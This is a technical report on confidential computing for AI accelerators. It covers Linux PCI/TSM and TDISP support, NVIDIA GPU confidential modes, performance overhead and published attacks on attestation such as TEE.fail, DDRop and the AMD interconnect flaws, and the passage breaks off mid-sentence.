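PCI/TSM is the Linux layer for all these architectures. On the host, it sends the TSM requests to authenticate a device and encrypt its link. Inside the VM, it sends requests to lock an interface and later to start it. The VM's requests pass through the hypervisor and the host kernel to the TSM. The Linux kernel's *kernel/linux.git/drivers/pci/tsm.c, branch v7.2-rc5* (2025) describes this route as purely a transport, because the host kernel is outside the VM's trust boundary.

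Developers divided the work into four phases, as Linux Plumbers' *Confidential Devices (TEE I/O)* sets out:

| Phase | Work | Known progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Device authentication and link encryption, on the host | AMD's part in Linux 6.19; Intel's under review in July |
| 2 | Lock and accept, inside the VM | AMD and Arm patches posted for comment |
| 3 | Private DMA and MMIO, on the host | Available in AMD's development tree |
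| 4 | Attestation | Under discussion; part of Arm's proposed patches |

Linux 6.19 lets an AMD host encrypt the link to a device, but it doesn't let a VM admit that device to private memory. Williams (2025), in *[GIT PULL] PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, asked Linus Torvalds to merge the code on 5 December 2025, and the kernel's automatic merge notice followed the next day. The merged code has only "skeleton support" for binding interfaces and passing on a VM's requests.

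The shared source file hadn't changed between November 2025 and the fifth test release of Linux 7.2 in August 2026, so it still lacked the functions for use inside a VM. Intel's driver was also late. Xu (2026), in *[PATCH v2 00/31] PCI/TSM*, aimed for Linux 7.1 and called that target "quite aggressive", but reviewers were still discussing the series in July.

With AMD's February 2026 patches, Kardashevskiy's *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, an administrator would lock a device by writing to one file in the VM, accept it by writing to another, and then load the driver. DMA to private memory would work immediately. The patches stop Linux from forcing an accepted device to use bounce buffers. They leave certificates and measurements to phase 4, so a VM that relied on these patches alone could accept a device without checking who made it.

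Acceptance also disrupts any driver that is already running. The Linux kernel's *device core* patch calls it "a violent operation" because it invalidates existing DMA and MMIO mappings. Most drivers can start after acceptance, but some devices need a driver to configure them before the lock. For those devices, Linux has to start a driver, remove it, and start one again after acceptance.

TDISP allows an accepted device to use both private and shared memory, but in February 2026 Williams wrote that Linux's DMA code wasn't ready for this. Jason Gunthorpe, another kernel developer, replied that the device can still reach shared pages, but through the IOMMU's trusted path, so Linux has to set up different translations when the device changes modes.

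### The debate over who should authenticate a device

Some Linux developers want the kernel to authenticate any device that supports SPDM, with or without confidential VMs. An administrator installs trusted root certificates in the kernel's keyring, and the kernel checks each device against them. In a January 2023 discussion that included Samuel Ortiz, a developer argued that users and vendors should decide how to use the authentication service. Having the kernel authenticate devices makes sense for a company that runs its own servers and trusts its host kernel.

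A cloud tenant can't rely on the host kernel in this way. *TDISP enablement* argues that if a user distrusts the host, the vendor's TSM must handle both SPDM and IDE. Williams gives the same reason for having the TSM install the encryption keys. The VM needs to query a component it trusts about whether it can certify the device, and host Linux isn't one. There is also a practical obstacle, because only one of the architectures publishes a way for an operating system to load keys into the root port.

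Other developers would let a program outside the kernel decide, and that program could consult a remote verifier. Reference values and lists of revoked certificates change often, and a verifier can update them without a new kernel. In the review of Arm's patches, one developer argued that Linux shouldn't automatically load a driver for a device that can become trusted, and that a program should attach the driver after attestation instead. With remote verification, however, the VM can't use its GPU if it can't reach the verifier.

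Poirier proposed authenticating the device after the lock and before acceptance. At that point the settings are fixed, and the device can't yet read private memory. Linux would notify a program in the VM when the lock was complete, and the program would obtain a decision before letting the process continue.

These approaches can work together. The TSM has to run the SPDM session to keep the keys away from the host. The VM or its remote verifier can then evaluate the evidence, and the VM's kernel can withhold the driver until it receives approval. The TSM shouldn't make the final decision, because it has no information about which firmware versions a tenant accepts.

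Combining the existing code is harder. In May 2026, Francis noted that PCI/TSM worked only with devices that support IDE or TDISP, which excluded SPDM-only devices. He had written a workaround but found it "hackier" the more he thought about it.

### What a tenant can use today

Intel has announced TDX Connect support for its Xeon 6 processors. AMD's developers have tested SEV-TIO with real devices. The EPYC 9005 series is probably the generation that supports it, because AMD lists that series among the processors that the IDE flaws may affect. Besides a new processor, the server needs suitable firmware, a TDISP device, and host and guest kernels that support all the steps.

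Standard Linux didn't provide the complete path for admitting a device to private memory in the August 2026 test release. A developer could try it on AMD hardware with AMD's published experimental kernels, but a company would have to maintain those kernels itself. A cloud provider's private kernel may also support it, so some clouds may be able to admit devices this way even without complete support in standard Linux.

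Google's TPU 8tx, an AI chip the company designed itself, is the most prominent recent candidate. *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that AMD describes the system as the first cloud TPU with hardware-enforced confidential computing. Its host processors are fifth-generation EPYC chips. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* suggests that Google did not use its Axion processor because Google's audited confidential-computing software runs only on x86. Neither account establishes that the TPU uses SEV-TIO or TDISP, and Google could protect the data by another method.

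No cloud provider appears to have publicly documented a service in which a tenant's VM checks a TDISP accelerator and admits it to private memory. A provider could truthfully advertise "encrypted PCIe" while offering only phase 1, so a tenant who needs such a service should ask whether the accelerator reads private memory directly, and whether the VM itself can inspect the interface report and refuse the device.

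### The speed gained by avoiding bounce buffers

There also appear to be no published measurements comparing direct DMA with bounce buffers on the same confidential VM and accelerator. In its white paper, AMD says only that SEV-TIO has the "potential" to improve performance. Intel lists an April 2026 performance study of TDX with NVIDIA's H100. That system uses bounce buffers, so the study can measure their overhead but not how much of it TDX Connect would remove.

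A rough calculation shows where the gain could matter. Take the 140-gigabyte model and 60-gigabyte-per-second link from the discussion of IDE, and assume that software in the VM can encrypt 10 gigabytes per second:

| Transfer | Bounce buffer | Direct DMA with IDE |
|---|---|---|
| Load all 140 GB once | 14 seconds | About 2.5 seconds |
| Send a 100-kilobyte prompt | 10 microseconds | About 2 microseconds |

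These figures are based on an assumed encryption rate and perfect overlap between encryption and transfer. They exclude fixed overhead, such as starting each transfer. A VM that uses more processor cores for encryption would narrow the gap.

If the model fits in the GPU's memory, the VM saves about 11 seconds at start-up and very little on each prompt. The gain is much larger if the model doesn't fit and the VM has to keep sending weights to the GPU. Sending 20 gigabytes for each step would take 2 seconds with the bounce buffer and about 0.35 seconds with direct DMA, so the VM would save about 1.65 seconds per step.

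## What current GPUs implement

NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100 uses SPDM but does not support IDE or TDISP. The GPU proves its identity and agrees on encryption keys over SPDM, then software in the VM encrypts the data and copies it through bounce buffers. Full trusted I/O lets the GPU read private memory directly over an encrypted link, but both the GPU and the processor must support it.

| | NVIDIA's Hopper design | Full trusted-I/O path |
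|---|---|---|
| SPDM requester | NVIDIA's driver in the VM | The processor's TSM |
| Encryption on the processor side | Software in the VM | Hardware in the PCIe port |
| What the GPU reads by DMA | Ciphertext in shared memory | The VM's private memory |
| Protection of the GPU's settings | NVIDIA's own firewall | TDISP lock and interface report |
| Processor required | SEV-SNP or TDX | SEV-TIO, TDX Connect or an equivalent |

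NVIDIA didn't have to wait for new processors because the Hopper design works with ordinary confidential VMs. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) dates the design's early-access release to July 2023, two and a half years before Linux gained initial support for PCIe link encryption. NVIDIA also assigns whole GPUs to each confidential VM, so tenants don't depend on the isolation between virtual functions of a shared GPU.

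### How the H100 protects data

In confidential mode, most of the GPU's memory becomes a "compute protected region". A firewall blocks the host from this region and from most control registers. The H100 stores data in its memory chips as plaintext, so it can compute on the data at nearly full speed. Those chips share a package with the GPU, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes attacks that open the package. The RTX PRO 6000, a newer card with external memory chips, encrypts the traffic to them, according to the August release notes from NVIDIA (2025).

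Several engines inside the H100 handle security, and each has its own session keys:

| Engine | Main tasks | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Answers SPDM requests, manages the GPU, reports memory faults | 6 |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Verifies signed commands, erases memory | 6 |
| Eight copy engines | Move bulk data into and out of protected memory | 32 |

Start-up goes roughly as follows:

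1. The GPU boots, checking NVIDIA's signatures on its firmware.
2. NVIDIA's driver in the VM opens an SPDM session with the GSP.
3. Both sides derive the 44 keys from the session's master secret.
4. The VM checks the GPU's attestation report and marks the GPU as ready. Until then, the driver refuses to run any work.

When the VM sends weights, a copy engine fetches the ciphertext from the bounce buffer by DMA, checks its AES-GCM tag and decrypts it into protected memory. Results return by the reverse path. Message counters block replays, as they do in SPDM and IDE.

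The session uses Diffie–Hellman, so it isn't quantum-resistant. During long sessions, NVIDIA's software can replace the keys used for copying data, but in August 2025 it couldn't do this in Hopper's multi-GPU mode or on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper.

### The GPU's identity and attestation keys

During manufacturing, NVIDIA fuses a unique device identity key into each GPU. The GPU uses this key to certify its attestation key, which depends on the firmware and signs the attestation reports. The verifier receives a chain of five certificates:

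| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|
| Root | The verifier's own trusted copy |
| Model | NVIDIA's driver |
| Provisioner | NVIDIA's driver |
| Device identity | The GPU |
| Attestation | The GPU |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier ignores it because a compromised driver could supply a false one. The verifier then uses an online NVIDIA service to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain.

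The attestation report contains 64 measurement records and identifies the versions of the driver and the GPU's boot firmware. The verifier uses those versions to download the matching reference values from NVIDIA.

A tenant can run this check inside the VM or use NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which also evaluates evidence from the processor. A tenant who uses the service relies on NVIDIA to make the GPU, publish the reference values, and judge the result. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* recommends releasing secrets, such as a model's decryption key, to the VM only after attestation succeeds.

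Skipping attestation is particularly risky because of the GPU's developer mode, which keeps encryption on but gives access to performance counters that can reveal what a program is doing. The driver normally refuses to run work until the GPU is marked as ready, but this doesn't protect the tenant because a GPU in developer mode starts out marked as ready. Attestation detects developer mode because a GPU in that mode fails the check.

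### What researchers found on an H100

NVIDIA publishes few technical details about its confidential mode, so Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of how it works. They modified NVIDIA's open-source kernel drivers to record each step and intercepted calls from its closed-source software to other libraries. They also inspected shared memory from the hypervisor and compared their observations with NVIDIA's patents.

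The test server had two AMD EPYC processors and eight H100s, but its software could assign only one GPU to a confidential VM. Trusted I/O was also unavailable. The findings therefore apply to a single H100 using bounce buffers and driver versions 550 and 570.

The researchers identified six paths between the VM and the GPU:

| Path | What NVIDIA protects | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Encrypted commands and replies | Message headers and positions in the queue |
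| Memory transfers through the GSP | Encrypted data | Timing that depends on size |
| Memory fault reports | Encrypted reports | A pointer that moves with each fault |
| Unified memory, which moves pages between processor and GPU | Encrypted operations, signed set-up commands | Set-up commands and their queue |
| Memory erasure | Signed commands | The commands themselves and the completion signal |
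| CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs | Unknown | Unknown |

The command queue has the most serious weakness. The host can't read or forge a command, but it can change the fields that the driver and GPU use to determine which message comes next. Gu and colleagues warn that the host might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands this way. They also found that the header can reveal the type of some longer commands.

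An attacker on the host can easily find the queue. A table in shared memory lists the addresses of the queue's parts, starting with the table's own address, so the attacker can check the first value on each 4,096-byte page until one matches that page's address.

If the host forged the exposed completion signal, the driver might reuse memory before the GPU had erased it. This is an inference from the design, as the researchers didn't demonstrate such an attack.

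None of these findings exposed a tenant's weights or prompts, but they show that some of the information needed to process messages in the right order is unencrypted, even though the contents of most messages are encrypted. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the queue information as well, and hiding the timing differences.

One test of the firewall read all 4.2 million register locations in a 16-megabyte window. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA doesn't publish what these registers do, so the test couldn't establish whether leaving them visible is safe.

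The largest unknown is CUDA, which handles the weights, prompts and GPU programs. Its driver is closed-source. The researchers saw it collect encryption keys but couldn't follow what it did with them, so they could only suggest how it should protect each kind of data. They also couldn't establish which engine inside the GPU produces the attestation report, because NVIDIA's patents and one of its talks differ on this.

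In a later experiment, described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) copied 8.25 gibibytes from a GPU to a confidential VM and recorded the VM's decryption calls, which processed 8.44 gibibytes. This strongly suggests that CUDA encrypts bulk data, but it doesn't show how CUDA protects smaller items, such as the settings for each GPU program.

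Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA's security response team, but their paper doesn't mention a reply. They note that newer drivers use separate keys for memory erasure, whereas older ones reused a key from another task, but they don't attribute this change to their report.

### What Blackwell and Rubin add

NVIDIA markets Blackwell as the industry's first GPU capable of trusted I/O, but its documents are less clear about whether customers can use the feature. In one white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe TDISP and IDE as an alternative to bounce buffers for customers with a compatible processor, firmware and driver, but later place this alternative "in the future".

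The software evidence supports the second description. NVIDIA's release notes from the same month list only bounce-buffer modes. Gu and colleagues report that driver 590 still used bounce buffers on Hopper and Blackwell, and Asad and Grunseid found them in use with driver 595 in 2026. In October 2026, *CVM-STORE* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues) described TDISP as "not yet widely commercially available".

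NVIDIA describes its Blackwell hardware as ready for TDISP, but there appears to be no public example of a tenant using it. A newer driver could change this. Any PCIe switch between the processor and the GPU must also let encrypted IDE traffic pass through.

Blackwell's other main addition, encryption for the NVLink connections between GPUs, is in use. The next generation, Rubin, extends protection to a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a single protected domain of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors in the Vera Rubin NVL72 system.

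| Feature | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU attestation | Available | Available | Advertised as part of rack-scale protection |
| Encrypted copies through bounce buffers | Available | Available | Unclear |
| TDISP and IDE | Not offered | Announced, no confirmed use | Unclear |
| NVLink encryption | Not in the multi-GPU mode | Available for up to 8 GPUs | Advertised for 72 GPUs |

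Rack-scale protection is best treated as an announced feature until NVIDIA documents how it works or someone tests it. "Unclear" in the last column means the answer can't be determined from the advertisement.

### Why the links between GPUs matter

In tensor parallelism, a common way to split a large model across GPUs, each GPU holds part of every layer and computes a partial result. The GPUs combine these results before moving to the next layer, so they exchange data many times for each token the model generates. This data is derived from users' prompts and travels over NVLink, which PCIe encryption doesn't protect.

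Hopper's multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, leaves NVLink unencrypted. It assigns all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches between them to one VM, so no other tenant shares the links. NVIDIA says that leaving NVLink unencrypted improves performance, and that attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. Someone who physically tapped an NVLink connection or compromised a switch might still be able to read or alter the traffic.

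Blackwell has encryption hardware for NVLink. It runs at or near link speed, according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* Software support came later than the hardware, and in August 2025 NVIDIA's software still limited each Blackwell VM to one GPU. A forum user later reported eight B200s working with driver 590, and NVIDIA now lists support for up to eight GPUs on its B200 and B300 servers.

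*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested B300 servers that several confidential tenants can share. The host divides the GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight. Separate tenants could run at the same time. In a VM with two GPUs, data moved between the GPUs at 510 gigabytes per second.

However, a tenant can't verify how the host has configured the switches. Yin and Wang found that the attestation evidence omits both the host program that manages the NVLink network and the routes it sets. Misrouted data should still be unreadable to another tenant if the encryption works as advertised.

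Public evidence for NVLink encryption is mostly indirect. It consists of NVIDIA's statement that the encryption exists, working multi-GPU VMs, and performance tests showing overhead that rises with NVLink traffic. Nobody appears to have published captured traffic, a full specification or an independent security analysis.

NVIDIA connects its own CPUs to its GPUs with NVLink-C2C, a proprietary link that PCIe IDE doesn't apply to either. NVIDIA advertises protection across the CPUs and GPUs in Vera Rubin, but a tenant would need to know whether the link is encrypted or only isolated from other users.

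A network card can normally read GPU memory directly through GPUDirect RDMA, but NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list this feature as incompatible with confidential mode. When a model spans several servers, data sent between them therefore has to go through the VM, which adds copying and encryption.

### AMD and other accelerators

AMD's SEV-TIO is a feature of its CPUs, so it doesn't show that AMD's Instinct GPUs can serve as the attached device. A tenant renting an Instinct GPU would need separate evidence that it supports SPDM, IDE and TDISP, and that AMD provides certificates and reference values for it. A tenant would need equivalent evidence for Google's confidential TPU.

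Gu and colleagues cite other designs for Graphcore's IPUs and neural processing units, where designers often have more freedom to change the hardware. Early GPU research was harder because the hardware was closed. Graviton, proposed in 2018, required changes to the GPU's command processor, so its designers could test it only in emulation. HIX, another proposal, left PCIe and GPU memory open to physical attacks.

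### Measurements of the overhead

The results below compare the same GPU with confidential computing on and off. They come from the work already introduced and from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). All the tests used Intel's TDX. Inference means running a trained model, and throughput is the amount of output per second.

| GPU | Work | Throughput lost |
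|---|---|---|
| H100 | Inference, Mistral-7B | 17.7% |
| H100 | Inference, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21.1% |
| Four B200s | Inference, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s | Inference, MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.8% and 3.6% in two tests |
| Eight B200s | Training, in-house models with 41 and 43 billion parameters | 10–13% |
| B300 | Inference, several set-ups | 13–27% |
| B300 | Inference, Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% |

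The B200 results come from Asad and Grunseid. Yin and Wang measured the larger B300 losses, mostly in single runs, and NVIDIA measured the smaller ones. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but only two of its 14 test configurations reached that level.

Differences in software probably explain much of the gap between the two B300 results. NVIDIA used SGLang, a program for serving language models, modified for confidential mode. Yin and Wang tested vLLM, a similar program, largely as released. Asad and Grunseid found a similar contrast on one B200, where unmodified SGLang lost 35–39% and a patched version with better settings lost less than 1%. A tenant who installs standard software shouldn't expect the lowest figure.

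### Why transfers suffer most

Computation inside the GPU runs at nearly full speed. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication at 99.8% of its normal speed. The overhead comes from moving data or commands between the VM and the GPU.

Bulk copies slow down because the VM encrypts them in software. In one program on a B300, the speed of copying to the GPU fell from 55.5 to 11.3 gigabytes per second. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second on a B200, where roughly one processor core did the encryption for each GPU. This matches the rate assumed in the earlier comparison of bounce buffers with direct DMA.

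Adding threads within the same program didn't help, but running several separate programs raised the B300's rate to 34 gigabytes per second. Yin and Wang used a related technique to cut the loading time of the GPT-OSS-120B model from 287 to 8.4 seconds. Both times are for confidential mode, so the default loader caused most of the delay.

Small operations have a different problem. Each time the VM tells the GPU to start a piece of work, the command takes a protected route. On a B200, this raised the cost of one command from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid simulated a model that needs 181 commands to produce its next tokens:

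| How the VM sends the commands | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2.6 milliseconds | 6.4 milliseconds |
| Recorded and sent as one group | 2.5 milliseconds | 2.6 milliseconds |

The extra 12 microseconds per command accounts for about 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds added in the first row. The researchers treat 12 microseconds as a minimum, because the figure rose to about 31 with eight GPUs in confidential mode. Grouping commands or giving the GPU more work per command avoids nearly all of this delay.

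Confidential mode can also make a normal optimisation slow inference down. By default, vLLM prepares the next step while copying out the results of the last one, which saves about 3 milliseconds per step on a B300 with confidential mode off. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for the copy, and the same approach adds about 4 milliseconds per step. Turning the optimisation off recovered 57% of the lost throughput in Yin and Wang's test.

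Confidential mode slows work more when that work repeatedly moves data to and from the GPU. For example, a serving program can save a conversation's state in the VM's memory and restore it when the user returns. Confidential mode increased the delay for this by 131%, although changing the scheduling reduced the increase to 2%.

Direct DMA with IDE would help most with loading models and moving saved conversations. It wouldn't remove the overhead of encrypting NVLink traffic. Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire 10–13% loss in training performance to encrypted communication between GPUs, so a company training a large model could see little benefit from TDISP.

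## What genuine attestation evidence does not establish

Someone who sends a confidential prompt to an AI service can't inspect the server. They can only check signed evidence from its processor and GPU, usually through software that acts for them, and reason as follows:

1. The GPU's evidence is genuine, and the GPU runs acceptable firmware in confidential mode.
2. The processor's evidence is genuine, and the confidential VM it describes is intact.
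3. That GPU serves that VM.
4. The user's connection ends inside that VM.

Therefore, the prompt is protected from the server's operator. A company that uploads model weights to a rented server relies on the same argument.

The claim about the GPU's evidence has held up best, since none of the attacks below forges a GPU's signature or steals its attestation key. Researchers have found ways to make each of the other three claims false while the evidence still looks valid.

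The claims also depend on one another. The GPU signs its own measurements, but the user learns from the VM which GPU the VM is using, and trusts the VM because of the processor's evidence. If an attacker can forge the processor's evidence, the user has little reason to believe the last two claims either.

### Stealing the key behind the processor's evidence

Server processors encrypt a confidential VM's memory before the data leaves the chip, so a person who taps the wires to the memory modules sees only ciphertext. But unlike IDE, this encryption is deterministic and lacks freshness. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and the processor can't tell whether the ciphertext it reads back is the latest version or an old one. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel's earlier design for desktop chips was stronger but protected at most 512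 megabytes, while servers need protection for up to a terabyte.

TEE.fail, disclosed in October 2025, exploits the deterministic encryption. Using second-hand equipment, Chuang and colleagues built an interposer for DDR5, the memory in current servers, for less than $1,000. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's software.

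Researchers recovered the private key of an Intel component by observing encrypted memory traffic while it signed attestation evidence on a server with 5th-generation Xeon processors. The server had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a verifier would have considered it fully patched. The stolen key certifies the keys that sign TDX evidence. Anyone who has it can produce a valid report describing any VM while running the actual workload on an unprotected computer.

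Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from an encryption library running inside a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5 processors. These processors can hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from someone with access to the memory bus. The AMD result exposes a secret inside one VM, while the Intel result lets an attacker forge evidence for any VM.

Neither AMD nor Intel plans a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations because SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks. Intel (2025) takes the same position and lists its 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected. Intel also told the researchers that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption hardware, so existing servers will remain vulnerable.

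### Making a genuine processor sign a false report

DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, exploits the lack of freshness. Its interposer drops chosen writes to memory. The processor then reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly, and continues as if the writes had succeeded.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 worth of parts for its interposer. An attacker can install it in minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software. As in TEE.fail, the attacker must also control the host's software. Earlier DDR5 interposers only observed traffic and worked only if the attacker slowed the memory bus, while this one works with the bus at full speed.

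The researchers demonstrated two attacks on Intel TDX:

- They switched a victim's VM into debug mode, copied its memory in plaintext and then restored the original settings. Each attempt had a 50% chance of turning on debug mode. Afterwards, the victim's attestation status was unchanged.
- They started a VM of their own and replaced its launch measurement, the hash of the software it started with, with that of a legitimate VM. The TDX module then issued a valid report containing the false measurement.

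The first attack works only in TDX's default memory protection mode. An optional stronger mode adds a cryptographic check that would prevent the first attack but not the second.

For a remote user, the false measurement is the more serious problem. Intel can revoke a signing key's certificate if it learns the key was stolen, but a DDRop attack leaves no stolen key to revoke, because a genuine processor signed the false report with its own key.

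DDRop also interferes with VMs on AMD's SEV-SNP, but the researchers report forged evidence only for TDX. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading data. The researchers told Intel and AMD before publishing, but both companies' existing policies exclude this kind of attack, so tenants have little reason to expect a fix for current hardware.

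### Should physical attacks count?

Intel and AMD designed these processors for datacentres, where the operator is supposed to keep strangers away from the servers. AMD's technical paper on SEV-SNP listed physical attacks of this kind as out of scope long before TEE.fail. Protecting against them would also add overhead, because the processor would have to store and check extra data on every access to guarantee freshness for a terabyte of memory.

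*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) also argues that a cloud provider caught tampering with its own servers would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain.

De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider. They say an attacker could get the necessary access through a rogue technician, tampering while the server is in transit, or an order from law enforcement. The provider's concern for its reputation offers little protection in these cases, because the attacker isn't the company acting in its own interest.

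The makers' position is weakest where the operator has no reputation to lose. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks that accept any computer with valid evidence, wherever it is. The owner of such a computer can attach an interposer at home.

The exclusion fairly describes what the hardware can do, but it conflicts with the common claim that a tenant doesn't have to trust the provider. Trusting the provider's staff and suppliers may be acceptable for most business data, but a bribed technician with a $159 device is a realistic threat to model weights that a foreign government might want to steal.

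### Software attacks on AMD's interconnect

A cloud operator can also attack the processor's evidence without touching the hardware. In 2025 and 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich found four such attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP. All four target Infinity Fabric, the network inside AMD's chips that connects processor cores, memory controllers and devices.

*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* traces the problem to a change in which components are trusted. On an ordinary server, the BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer) and the hypervisor are trusted to configure the interconnect correctly. SEV-SNP treats both as untrusted, yet both can still change some of the settings. The Secure Processor, which sets up and enforces SEV-SNP's protections, relies on its reads and writes reaching the right place. If the host can divert them, the Secure Processor may proceed as if it had protected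 the memory when it hasn't.

In the Fabricked attack, a malicious BIOS diverts the Secure Processor's writes during setup of the RMP, SEV-SNP's record of page ownership. This leaves the table incomplete, so it no longer keeps the hypervisor out of protected memory. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde used this to forge attestation reports and turn on debugging in a victim's VM.

*Mior* (2026) reaches the same result through a separate flaw, in which the writes go to the memory of a graphics card that the attacker controls. The researchers believe that the Secure Processor reads the values back to check them, and the card can return them, so start-up finishes without an error. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the debugging attack worked in all 1,000 attempts. The team also gave a malicious VM the measurement of a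 harmless one.

In *Staleus*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) found a setting that makes the Secure Processor ignore the CPU's caches and work with outdated data from main memory. The hypervisor can then forge the record that holds a VM's attestation data and debugging policy.

*BREAKFAST*, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, shows that a hypervisor can trick the Secure Processor into changing the settings of other components. They used this to switch off the SEV-SNP checks in the IOMMU, which let devices under the hypervisor's control read and write a confidential VM's memory. With that access they forged attestation and enabled debugging, succeeding every time in at most 25 milliseconds.

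| Attack | What the attacker must control | Tested on | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS | EPYC | Fixed; CVE-2025-54510 |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Acknowledged; CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | EPYC 9124 (Zen 4), EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | Advisory; CVE-2025-54509 |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a PCIe device | EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | Firmware dated 12 August 2026; delivery to server makers planned for December |

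A cloud operator controls everything in the second column, so these attacks fall within SEV-SNP's threat model. AMD has treated them as vulnerabilities.

A fix helps a tenant only after the cloud provider installs it. For Mior, AMD supplies the firmware to server makers, who build it into a BIOS update for their customers, so many servers are probably still vulnerable in early December 2026. The researchers think Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors may also be affected, but they had no setup in which they could change the BIOS of those chips.

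More flaws of this type seem likely. The four attacks have different causes, and Mior is unrelated to the Fabricked fix. The interconnect's configuration is spread across dozens of components, and the researchers consider it too complex to test exhaustively or verify formally.

The processor's cores can also leak data. *SKYFALL*, disclosed in November 2026, lets a malicious hypervisor read data that a confidential VM has left in the processor's cache. In one test, the researchers recovered a disk encryption key. AMD issued new microcode and planned to deliver it to server makers that month.

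### Google's review of Intel TDX

Intel's TDX has had serious software flaws too. In February 2026, Google published *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), a review it carried out with Intel's help. The review examined version 1.5 of the TDX module, which can move a running VM from one server to another. Migration and support for nested VMs had added 34,862 lines of code since version 1.0.

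They found five vulnerabilities. One, in the migration feature, let a malicious hypervisor take over a confidential VM completely. The other four could leak the TDX module's own private memory. None required physical access. Intel fixed all five in versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14 of the module, depending on the processor, and Google found no evidence that anyone had used them against its customers.

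The review was limited. The researchers had no source code for MCHECK, which checks the processor's configuration, and they left out the separate VM that manages migration because it wasn't ready. They concentrated on migration and nested VMs rather than TDX Connect, which deserves its own review.

To guard against flaws that the makers have fixed, a verifier should refuse evidence from versions older than the latest fix. Intel's evidence contains security version numbers, and when Intel fixes a serious flaw, it can make evidence from older versions show a reduced security level. AMD derives the key that signs its reports partly from the firmware version, so a server with old firmware shouldn't be able to pass as an updated one. Checking versions doesn't help against someone who has stolen an Intel signing key, because they can claim any version.

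### What these attacks mean for trusted I/O

No one appears to have tried any of these attacks on a server that uses SEV-TIO or TDX Connect, so their effect on those technologies is inferred from the designs.

BreakFAST is the most directly relevant to SEV-TIO, because a hypervisor that can switch off the IOMMU's checks might be able to connect a device the VM never approved. Fabricked and Mior corrupt the RMP, which those checks depend on.

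On Intel systems, DDRop corrupts protected page tables. TDX Connect uses the same kind of table for a GPU's DMA, so false entries would probably misdirect the GPU's requests too.

TDISP and IDE can't fix any of this, because they protect the GPU and the link. An attacker who can read the VM's memory gets the weights before IDE encrypts them, even if the GPU is genuine, locked and correctly configured throughout.

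### Borrowing a GPU from another computer

Even if a GPU's evidence is genuine, the GPU may not be running the user's workload. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with dstack, software from Phala Network for running applications in TDX. Having already broken TDX attestation, they could present NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran two applications, a notebook server and a front end for a language model, without any TEE protection while passing NVIDIA's check.

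A GPU's attestation evidence can have a valid signature and show acceptable firmware without identifying the VM that is using the GPU. A nonce doesn't help, because an attacker can relay it.

Normally, the VM fills this gap by checking the GPU's evidence before sending any work. A user who knows that the VM is running the expected software can rely on its checks. As the researchers explained in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, confidential VMs are the trust anchor for NVIDIA's GPU protection, so breaking the VM's attestation also breaks the GPU's.

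### Would TDISP prevent this?

TDISP binds a GPU to a VM much more tightly than the H100's design does, because the VM can check through the TSM whether the GPU it verified is the one at the other end of the encrypted stream. If the server's processor is intact, this stops the hypervisor from substituting another GPU.

But it is the VM that gets the answer, and a remote user has to learn it from the VM. If an attacker has stolen the processor's signing key, there may be no VM and no TSM at all, only a program that writes the expected answers:

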